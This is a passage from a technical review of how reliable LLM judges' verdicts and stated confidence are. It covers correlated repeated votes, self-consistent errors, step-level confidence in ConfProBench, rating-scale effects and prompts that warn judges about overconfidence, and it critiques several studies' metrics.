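Repeated verdicts from real judges also add little independent information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models decide whether a response matched a reference answer, ten times per item at temperature 0.7, using three prompts, one of which withheld the reference answer. On the easier of their two sets, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For Qwen3-32B with the standard prompt, ten verdicts were worth 1.34, and by their formula twenty would be worth 1.37.

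They also estimated the judges' error rates from the repeated verdicts alone, using a standard statistical model that assumes the runs are independent and so treats agreement between them as evidence of accuracy. The model underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and test set, by a median of 31 points.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found high correlations for pairwise verdicts on LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 pairs. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. On a test of length bias that pads replies with harmless filler, the same judge had a bias rate of 0.547, compared with about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Length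 bias may therefore be one of the tendencies its runs share, although the experiment doesn't connect the two results.

Asking several different models instead of sampling one repeatedly helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families are worth about two independent votes, and their majority did not meaningfully beat the best single judge on any dataset. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 items that a specialised judging model had rated wrongly with high confidence. LLM judges repeated the wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected from their general rating habits. Human raters were split on many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may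 be defensible ratings.

### Ding's test of agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studies how well a model's agreement with itself across repeated samples predicts whether its majority answer is correct. Ding presents the study as a warning about judges, but the models in it answered questions rather than acting as judges.

In a graduate course, 53 participants each ran OpenAI models on an assigned set of questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The models were GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four-option questions, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. This produced 265,000 samples, in 5,300 entries of 50.

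Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the Spearman rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows four of the six GPQA results. The last column is an approximation derived from the other reported figures.

| Model on GPQA | Majority answer right | Spearman correlation | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Right among these | Right among the rest |
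|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 52% | 35% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, with at least 80% agreement on 77% of its entries, but 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. It was no more accurate than mini, so its higher agreement raised confidence but not accuracy. Still, for every model, high-agreement answers were right more often than the rest.

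Ding calls GPT-4.1 the frontier model, but it dates from April 2025 and answered these questions without being told to reason. In a small follow-up with newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Its overall accuracy was 58%, surprisingly low for a 2026 model, so flaws in the set-up or the answer key may explain some of the errors. Ding acknowledges that some questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled. When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer that all the samples agree on is counted as a confident error, and this affects the measured error rate of the most consistent models most.

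Many of the errors did not depend on the wording of the prompt. Participants wrote their own prompts, and an average of 2.5 participants ran each question under the same condition. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question.

Ding also shuffled the answer options on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 mini's most frequent answer stayed the same across orders on only 35% of them, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The drop is odd because the correct answers in the original order were already spread evenly over the four letters, so a preference for certain letters should lower accuracy about as much in any order. Chance or a mistake in matching the shuffled letters to the answers could explain the drop, so this control is weak evidence that position caused the agreement.

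The 48% error rate can't be applied to a judge's verdicts, because it depends on the model and on how hard the questions are. But the experiments of Zhang and Martinez and of Yang and colleagues found correlated verdicts, which shows that the same mechanism affects judges. Agreement between samples may be even less reliable in pairwise judging. When a model guesses at an AIME question, its answers can scatter over many numbers, which makes the guessing easy to detect, and agreement was a better predictor on AIME than on GPQA for every model. Guesses agree more often in pairwise judging because a verdict can be wrong in only one way. If a judge picks at random ten times, the more common verdict still gets 62% of the votes on average.

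### Errors sorted by their votes

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) compared vote shares with stated confidence on especially persistent errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 200 questions from each of three benchmarks, five times per question, without seeing the answer options. The researchers then showed each model its own reasoning and asked it to state its confidence from 0 to 100.

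They divided the questions into three groups: those where the most common answer was correct, those where it was wrong but at least one of the five samples had the right answer, and those where no sample did. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

| Comparison | Vote share | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers against errors where no sample was right | 0.48–0.61 | 0.60–0.77 |
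| Errors where some sample was right against errors where none was | 0.06–0.20 | 0.45–0.62 |

In the second row, a value below 0.5 means that confidence was higher when no sample was right. Vote shares were thus close to chance at distinguishing the persistent errors from correct answers, while stated confidence could still distinguish them somewhat.

Part of this result follows from the grouping itself, which depends on the votes. When the majority is wrong but one of the five samples is right, the vote can't be unanimous, whereas it can be when no sample is right. Vote shares were therefore almost bound to do badly in the second row. The first row also puts them at a disadvantage, though a smaller one, because it leaves out the errors with a split vote that agreement could have flagged. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the leading answer's average lead over the runner-up was 97%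 of the votes when it was correct, 79% when no sample was correct, and only 33% when it was wrong but some sample was correct.

Across all errors, the two signals look much more alike. The study reports a median AUROC of 0.71 for the vote share of eight samples, and its six AUROCs for stated confidence have a median of about 0.69. The answers scored as correct may not be exactly the same for both medians, so the small difference means little.

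The selection doesn't explain everything, however. Even when no sample finds the right answer, the votes could scatter over several wrong ones, but they mostly did not. The grouping also didn't use stated confidence, so the selection doesn't explain why stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the stubborn errors.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model also gives in all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples vary in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The poor result follows from the definition, since no answer can have more agreement than a unanimous one.

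The results for P(True), the probability a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is correct, are more informative because this measure played no part in the selection. Its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on the ordinary errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on the self-consistent ones, so repeated errors are also harder to detect by a method that doesn't count votes. In larger models, self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common, while ordinary errors were much rarer, so checking for agreement may miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

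Those errors were mostly specific to one model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This seems to conflict with the strong correlation within panels of judges, but the questions here were open-ended, so two models could be wrong in different ways, whereas two judges that are both wrong about a pair always agree.

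### Combining votes with stated confidence

Agreement works best when a model is usually right and its occasional mistakes differ from run to run. It can also save computation even when it is a poor confidence score. In Ding's simulation, stopping once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate. Sending low-agreement questions from a cheap model to GPT-4.1 was less successful. It reached at most 36% accuracy, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question reached 40%.

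Stated confidence and votes can also be combined. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) did this with three open reasoning models on 17 question-answering tasks. They averaged the share of samples that give the most common answer with the mean confidence stated in those samples. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
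|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Vote share | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, two samples with both agreement and stated confidence did better than eight samples with either signal alone. This may be because the vote share from two samples can only be 100% or 50%, so on its own it leaves the answers in two large tied groups. If both samples give the same answer, with stated confidences of 80% and 90%, the combined score is (1.00 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.925. If they give different answers and the chosen one has a stated confidence of 90%, the score is (0.50 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.70. Agreement mostly determines which group an answer falls into, and stated confidence ranks the answers within each group.

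With eight samples, vote share alone had a higher AUROC than stated confidence alone on law questions (0.668 to 0.594) and on AIME, but a lower one on most other tasks. The score that combines the two is also not calibrated. When two samples agree on a wrong answer and both state 90%, the combined score is 0.95. Del and colleagues measured only AUROC, which does not detect miscalibration.

Ding's comparison, on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, was too small to show which signal predicts correctness best. Agreement had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 with correctness and stated confidence had 0.21, but both had wide margins of error, and the stated confidence was readable for only 39 questions. Averaging the signals' ranks gave a correlation of 0.30 and reduced ECE to 0.13, from 0.30 for agreement alone. But ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5 for any model, and GPT-4.1 mini answers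 about half of GPQA correctly, so the low ECE may be a coincidence.

Stated confidence can also change which answer wins the vote. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, weight each vote by the model's confidence in it. In a simple version, three runs for A at 60%, 55% and 60% total 1.75, and two runs for B at 95% and 90% total 1.85, so B wins with fewer votes. Across nine models and four datasets, weighted voting needed over 40% fewer samples on average than ordinary voting.

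The best-calibrated confidence measure was the least effective for weighting votes. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy over many questions, while weighted voting depends on confidence being higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. A judge that stated 70% on every run of a hard pair and 95% on every run of an easy one could be perfectly calibrated, but weighting its votes would not change the result. If every run picks the same wrong reply, no weighting can change the verdict.

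Combining stated confidence with agreement across samples can catch such an error only if the judge states lower confidence on it. Zhang and Martinez offer a little evidence on whether judges do this. One of their prompts also asked for a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated with the judges' errors at 0.18 to 0.31, so they contained only a little information about which items the judges got wrong.

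## Confidence stated for each step of a solution

A solution to a science problem can have ten or more steps, and one confidence score for the whole solution does not show which step the judge doubts. The judge can give a verdict and a confidence score for each step. In August 2025, Zhou, Chang and Wu released *ConfProBench*, a benchmark that tests these step-level confidence scores in multimodal models, which read images as well as text. It also tests whether a judge's confidence changes when a step is reworded without changing its meaning.

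### The solutions and the prompt

The problems come from ProJudgeBench, a benchmark that Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ProJudge*. Ten models wrote the solutions, and human annotators marked the steps that contained errors, which made up 21.6% of all steps. The labels distinguish seven types of error, such as a wrong calculation, a misread image or a missing solution. Zhou and colleagues took 1,200 of the problems, divided equally among mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and equally among middle school, high school and competition level. Images accompany 985 of them.

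Nine of the fourteen judges are open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The other five are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without its thinking mode.

The prompt contains the problem, the correct final answer and the full solution. The judge must first solve the problem, then return a list with a label (1 or 0) and a probability p that the step is correct for each step, plus an error type for each wrong step. If p is at least 0.5, the verdict is "correct" with confidence p. Otherwise, the verdict is "incorrect" with confidence 1 − p.

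Judges in practice often don't have the correct final answer, so they may do worse than these did. On the other hand, the prompt forbids any output except the list, so a model without hidden reasoning can't work out the solution first. The judge also rates all the steps in one reply, so its number for step 5 may depend on what it wrote for steps 1 to 4. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes a set-up that avoids this problem by asking about one step at a time and reading the token probabilities of "yes" and "no".

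### Rewording a step

Zhou and colleagues altered each problem in one of three ways, with 400 problems for each. Two of the ways change the text. Synonym substitution replaces ordinary words but keeps numbers, formulas and technical terms, and syntactic transformation changes the sentence structure, for example by reordering clauses. For both, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of every step, and the researchers picked one at random. The third way changes only the image, by rescaling it, rotating it, adding noise or inverting its colours. The researchers checked the results by hand and redid any that changed the meaning.

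All of these alterations should leave the judge's confidence unchanged. An invented step shows the difference between them and an edit that should change it:

| Version of the step | What should happen to the probability |
|---|---|
| We multiply the acceleration, 3 m/s², by the time, 4 s, and get a speed of 12 m/s. | – |
| We multiply the acceleration, 3 m/s², by the time, 4 s, and obtain a speed of 12 m/s. | Stay the same |
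| To get the speed, 12 m/s, we multiply the acceleration, 3 m/s², by the time, 4 s. | Stay the same |
| We multiply the acceleration, 3 m/s², by the time, 4 s, and get a speed of 14 m/s. | Fall sharply |

ConfProBench has no edits like the last one. It measures the response to errors on steps that the solvers themselves got wrong.

The robustness score has three parts. R is the share of steps on which the confidence changes by more than 1 point, M is the average size of those changes, and L is the share of steps with a change of more than 20 points. Then

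robustness = 0.4 × (1 − R) + 0.4 × (1 − 5M) + 0.2 × (1 − 5L),

and the best possible score is 1, or 100 in the tables.

Suppose the step above is one of five, and the judge gives each a probability of 0.95. After rewording, the judge gives this step 0.85 and still gives the others 0.95. R is 0.2, M is 0.1 and L is 0, so robustness is 0.32 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.72. If this step's probability falls to 0.45 instead, the confidence drops by 40 points to 0.55, and robustness is −0.08.

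But if the probability falls to 0.05, the judge is 95% confident that the step is wrong. Its confidence has not changed, so the formula gives a perfect score of 1 to a judge that has reversed its verdict. Comparing the probabilities instead of the confidences would fix this. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often verdicts reversed, so it is unclear how much this affects the results.

They also don't report a second run on the unaltered text. InternVL3-38B changed its confidence on 62% of the steps, but some of those changes might have happened without any rewording, because its output varies between runs.

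### Measuring sensitivity and calibration

The sensitivity score is the mean of seven differences, one for each type of error. Each difference is the average probability a judge states on correct steps minus its average on steps with that error. For example, if a judge averages 0.92 on correct steps and 0.40 on steps with calculation errors, the difference is 52 percentage points. A judge that always states the same number gets a score of 0.

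The correct and incorrect steps are different steps rather than two versions of the same step, so the difference in probability may partly reflect something other than the error. For example, wrong steps may be more common in hard problems, and a judge could lower its probability because a problem looks hard, without noticing the error. The sensitivity score also weights every error type equally, however rare. GPT-4.1's probability was only 2 points lower when the solution was missing, but 27 to 56 points lower for the other six types. Leaving out missing solutions would raise its sensitivity from 38.5 to 44.5.

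The calibration score is

calibration = 0.5 × (1 − 5 × ECE) + 0.5 × (1 − D),

where D is the difference between the ECE on correct steps and the ECE on wrong steps. The reported ECE on wrong steps is between 77% and 92% for every judge, and for some of them this is impossible. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking has 88%. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives correct and wrong steps equal weight, is 82, which it could reach only by catching at least 46% of the wrong steps. Even if it was 100% confident in all its other verdicts on wrong steps, its ECE on them could be at most about 77%.

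The figures would make sense if the calculation counted every verdict on a wrong step as a mistake, even when the judge correctly called the step wrong. The ECE would then just be the judge's average confidence on wrong steps, and judges would score worse for spotting errors confidently. The figures don't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that calibration on wrong steps urgently needs improvement. The overall ECE does not seem to have this problem, so it is the better measure of calibration.

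### Different winners on each measure

The table shows nine of the fourteen judges, ordered by the mean of their three scores. The last row is calculated for an imaginary judge that gives every step a probability of 78%, assuming that 21.6% of the steps are wrong, as in ProJudgeBench.

| Judge | Robustness | Sensitivity | Calibration score | Mean | Overall ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 63.1 | 48.3 | 48.6 | 53.3 | 4.3 |
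| GPT-4o | 57.4 | 30.7 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.6 | 38.5 | 37.7 | 49.9 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 51.2 | 42.1 | 51.6 | 48.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 81.1 | 15.9 | 41.6 | 46.2 | 7.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 49.9 | 30.6 | 44.5 | 41.7 | 7.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.4 | 11.6 | 26.0 | 38.3 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 74.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 68.1 | 6.6 | −48.0 | 8.9 | 45.2 |
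| Always states 78% | 100 | 0 | 71 | 57 | 0.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B is the most robust judge, Gemini with thinking is the most sensitive, and GPT-4o is the best calibrated. The measures conflict most clearly for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It ranks fourth of the fourteen judges in robustness, as rewording hardly changed its probabilities, but last in sensitivity. Its average probability was only 0.02 lower on steps with numerical errors than on correct steps.

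Robustness also fell as the InternVL3 models grew, from 77.4 with 8 billion parameters to 49.9 with 38 billion, while sensitivity rose from 11.6 to 30.6. A judge that uses more of the probability scale can shift its confidence further, so a fairer test compares the effect of rewording with the effect of an error. The average change per step from rewording is R × M, which is 1.9 points for GPT-4.1. The average gap between its confidence in correct and wrong steps is 38.5 points, about 20 times as large. The ratio is about 15 for Gemini with thinking, 8 for InternVL3-8B, 5 for InternVL3-38B and 2 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. These ratios don't capture reversed verdicts, but they separate informative judges from merely steady ones much better than the robustness score does. They also suggest that the larger InternVL3 really was less stable.

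Thinking improved Gemini's robustness and sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues note that its calibration score was lower with thinking, but its overall ECE improved slightly, from 4.8 to 4.3. The lower score comes entirely from the questionable comparison between correct and wrong steps.

Across the judges, changes to sentence structure disturbed confidence more than synonyms or altered images did. Calibration got worse as the problems got harder, but robustness stayed about the same. Calibration may have worsened because the judges' confidence did not fall as fast as their accuracy, as on the benchmarks that Radharapu and colleagues used.

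### A constant number beats every judge

Confidence that changes when only the wording does can't be a stable estimate of whether a step is correct. But a judge can also keep its confidence stable by ignoring the step, as the imaginary judge in the table does. That judge scores 100 for robustness and 0 for sensitivity, and its mean score is higher than any real judge's. Its ECE is close to 0 overall, 22% on correct steps and 78% on wrong ones, which gives a calibration score of 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.71.

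This result does not depend much on the exact share of wrong steps. A judge that always states the true share of correct steps has a higher mean score than Gemini when more than 10% and at most half of the steps are wrong. The benchmark's ranking by mean score therefore does not guard against constant confidence. The benchmark does so only if readers look at sensitivity separately.

Constant confidence also occurs in practice. *LiteSearch-VL* (2026) used a judge to compare search agents' answers with short reference answers and to state its confidence as 0, 1 or 2. The judge stated 2 in all 14,400 judgments. Most of these comparisons were probably easy, but the stated confidence could not help identify the judge's errors.

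A better test would include edits that introduce errors as well as edits that preserve meaning. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does this for verdicts, which should flip when an edit introduces an error and stay the same when it preserves meaning. The same edits could test confidence by measuring the change in the judge's probability that a step is correct. A proper scoring rule would also help, because it gives credit for separating correct steps from wrong ones. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) compares its judges by Brier score and log-loss, and reports ECE only as a supplement. However, its probabilities come from a trained readout of the model's internal state, not from numbers the judge writes.

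### Later results

The judges in ConfProBench date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. The evidence on newer judges mostly concerns their verdicts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) asked judges to find the step where a task went wrong, using 285 records. After a model reworded the reasoning at that step, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy went from 58.6% to 58.9% and GPT-4.1's from 61.1% to 62.5%, both within the margin of error. Individual verdicts may still have changed, since changes in opposite directions can cancel.

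The most detailed later results on stated confidence come from models rating their own steps as they solve a problem, rather than judging a finished solution. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and state their confidence in each step. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to the reference solutions, located the first error in 2,017 faulty solutions. The models' average confidence in these incorrect steps was still between 95.3% and 99.9%. Theron also asked the models how confident they were that everything so far was correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, this confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of the first errors and at 4.1% of comparable steps in correct solutions. The other three models almost never showed such a drop.

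The AUROC for telling steps before the first error from later ones, at the same position in the solution, was between 0.50 and 0.56. A confidence number after every step can therefore be practically useless for detecting errors. This result may not hold for current models, because the models tested are older and smaller than the best judges in ConfProBench.

Replacing the stated confidence affected what the models wrote next. When Theron set the confidence at the first error to 10% instead of 95%, the models' success rate was 4 to 23 percentage points higher. The same change after a correct step lowered the success rate by up to 23 points, as much as the largest gain from marking an error.

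Asking about each step is not always better than asking about the whole solution. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compared the two for a fine-tuned Llama model on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CoQA (conversational questions about a text). The table gives AUROCs for the model's own stated confidence and for scores from GPT-4.1 mini acting as a judge.

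| Source of the score | GSM8K: whole | GSM8K: by step | CoQA: whole | CoQA: by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |

Scoring by step helped on CoQA, where each step answers a separate question, but made the judge much worse on GSM8K. Some GSM8K solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and four of the six methods compared caught more of these when scoring by step. An untrained Llama judge, for example, caught 40% of them, up from 13% when scoring the whole solution. The two methods in the table caught fewer. The share caught fell from 50% to 30% with GPT-4.1 mini and from 5% to none with the model's own confidence.

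Mavi and colleagues propose using the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. This makes sense for flagging, since one bad step can spoil a solution, but the result is not a calibrated probability even if every step's confidence is. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, all ten are correct only about 60% of the time, while the lowest score is still 95%. Multiplying the confidences would give the right answer here but would be too pessimistic if errors tend to occur together.

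## Prompts that warn the judge and make it argue both sides

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to improve a judge's stated confidence, because it takes no labelled verdicts, repeated runs or access to the model's internals. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues compared a plain request for a confidence with four other prompts, using models that answered questions. The four prompts had the model reason first, rate its answer in a separate conversation, give a confidence for each step, or make several guesses with a probability for each. These prompts often lowered the calibration error, but they improved discrimination much less. With the reasoning prompt, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but nobody could use its confidence to tell the wrong answers from the right ones, because it never varied.

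Xiong and colleagues suspect that the models mostly stated multiples of five between 80% and 100% because they imitate how people talk about confidence. If so, the stated confidence depends partly on which numbers people often use, and a different scale could change it.

### Round numbers and the choice of scale

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested this on newer models, again by having them answer questions rather than judge outputs. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers to state its confidence, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of the answers it rated 95 were correct.

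The researchers then offered the models other scales and converted every reply to a value between 0 and 1. On a scale from 60 to 100, for example, 60 counts as 0, 80 as 0.5 and 100 as 1. They measured discrimination by metacognitive efficiency, which is 0 when confidence carries no information about which answers are right and 1 when it carries as much as the model's performance on the task would allow.

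| Scale offered | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0–73 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 60–100 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 3–38 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models adapted poorly to unusual scales. On the 0–100 scale, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered about 12 points. On the 60–100 scale, they covered only about 3, although the prompt defined 60 as no confidence. On the 3–38 scale, Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range in 21% of its replies. Multiples of five remained the most common choice even on scales whose endpoints were not round numbers.

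Dai and Wang recommend the 0–20 scale, which gave the highest efficiency for every model. It also seemed to improve calibration, but the size of the improvement depends on how the answers are binned. For GPT-5.2 on general knowledge, ECE with ten equally wide bins fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With bins that each held the same number of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from how the bins divided up a few numbers that the model gave often.

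Some of the discrimination figures can't be right either. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%. No answer can rank above those given 100, so its AUROC could be at most about 0.57, but the study reports 0.79. The mathematics scores are also suspiciously low. GPT-5.2 got 78% on GSM8K, where GPT-4 had already reached 93.6%. The scoring may have counted some right answers as wrong, which would make the models look more overconfident than they were.

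Counting the replies is enough to show the clustering. It matters for judges too, because even a correction fitted to labelled verdicts can't distinguish between two verdicts with the same stated confidence. The advantage of the 0–20 scale still needs to be replicated, preferably on judges.

### A warning and a debate in one reply

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to improve judges' confidence by adding two things to the prompt. One is a warning about overconfidence, and the other is an instruction to argue for both possible verdicts before choosing. The study covers up to 18 models and three sets of data:

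- AggreFact asks whether a source document supports a claim. Ten models judged 300 examples from each of nine tasks, 2,700 in all.
- SummEval has 100 news articles with 17 machine-written summaries each. Experts rated the summaries for consistency with the article, coherence and relevance, and 16 models judged them.
- HelpSteer2 has chatbot replies with ratings from three to five people each. Nine models judged 800 of them.

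Each verdict is pointwise and is either True or False. In the baseline prompt, called Rubric, the judge is asked for a verdict and a confidence in it from 0 to 100, with the scale explained in bands. These include 95 or more for trivially obvious cases, 70 to 84 for good evidence with minor ambiguity, and 45 to 54 for mixed evidence. A score below 25 means the judge should consider the opposite verdict.

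The full prompt keeps this rubric. Its additions, in a shortened and reworded form, are:

> Argue that the claim is true, with quotes from the source. Then argue that it is false. Weigh the two arguments and decide. You have often been too confident before, above all when you answered False, so look for reasons why you might be wrong before you give a high score.

The judge does all of this in a single reply, so the "debate" involves no second model. Every judge receives the same warning, whatever its record, so the warning is not feedback on its own performance.

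To measure calibration, Hsiao turns the verdict and the score into a single probability that the claim is true. The study doesn't write out the formula, but its graphs imply the obvious one. With a score c,

P(True) = c/100 for a verdict of True, and 1 − c/100 for a verdict of False.

A verdict of True with confidence 90 becomes a 0.90 probability of True, and False with confidence 90 becomes 0.10. The rubric also allows a verdict of True with confidence 30, which becomes 0.30 and so favours False.

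The calibration measure is adaptive ECE, which sorts the cases by P(True), divides them into bins with equal numbers of cases, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of its claims that are true. These figures can't be compared directly with the ECEs in earlier sections, which concern confidence in the verdict. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims that the judge accepts and the share of false claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

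The table shows the results on AggreFact in percent. The last column is the adaptive ECE with both the warning and the debate.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, Rubric | Balanced accuracy, full prompt | Adaptive ECE, Rubric | With warning only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 80.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 11.0 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
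| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7 | 78.0 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 81.9 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9 | 82.0 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5 | 82.7 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 | 83.0 | 13.1 | 11.9 | 11.2 |

The full prompt reduced the calibration error of all ten judges. GPT-4.1's error fell from 11.2% to 4.4% and GPT-5.4's from 12.7% to 9.1%. Hsiao repeated the test with six of the judges on other examples from the same nine tasks and found the same pattern.

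Hsiao calls the first five judges "pre-2025" and the last five "post-2025", but these labels don't match the study's list of release dates. The "pre-2025" group includes GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025. The "post-2025" group includes GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. "Older" and "newer" would be more accurate labels.

The newer judges were not better calibrated. The average error with the baseline prompt was about 11% in both groups, and with the full prompt it was 6.7% for the older judges and 7.9% for the newer ones. GPT-5.4 had a higher error with the full prompt (9.1%) than GPT-4o had without it (8.0%). The groups differed in how the full prompt changed their balanced accuracy, which fell by an average of 1.8 points for the older judges and rose by 0.7 for the newer ones.

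### What the warning does and what the debate does

Hsiao also added the components one at a time. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, with the older judges first in each cell and the newer ones second.

| Change to the prompt | Balanced accuracy | Adaptive ECE | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the warning to Rubric | −0.7 / 0.0 | −4.5 / −3.6 | +18.9 / +11.6 |
| Add the debate to Rubric | −0.8 / +0.3 | 0.0 / +0.2 | +6.1 / +2.1 |
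| Add the debate to the warning | −1.0 / +0.6 | 0.0 / +0.5 | +3.0 / +0.5 |
| Add free reasoning to the warning | +0.4 / +0.4 | +0.1 / +0.4 | −2.5 / −3.1 |
| Add the warning and the debate to Rubric | −1.8 / +0.7 | −4.5 / −3.1 | +22.0 / +12.1 |

The warning accounts for nearly all of the improvement in calibration. The debate alone doesn't change the calibration error, and when Hsiao added it to the warning, the error rose by about two points for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A user who only wants better calibration could therefore leave out the debate and avoid a much longer reply.

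What the debate does add is spread, Hsiao's measure of how evenly the probabilities fill the range from 0 to 1. With B equally wide bins and a share q_b of the cases in bin b,

spread = (1/√B) Σ √q_b.

The spread is 32% if all cases fall into the same one of ten bins, and 100% if they fill all ten equally. Hsiao suggests that arguing for both verdicts keeps the judge from settling on one side, whereas a judge that reasons freely builds a case for a single answer, which pushes the probability towards it. This would explain why free reasoning narrowed the spread.

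But a higher spread helps only if the probabilities also separate true claims from false ones better. If half the claims were true, a perfect judge that gave every true claim a probability of 1 and every false claim a probability of 0 would have a spread of only 45%. A judge that wrote random numbers between 0 and 100 would get close to 100%.

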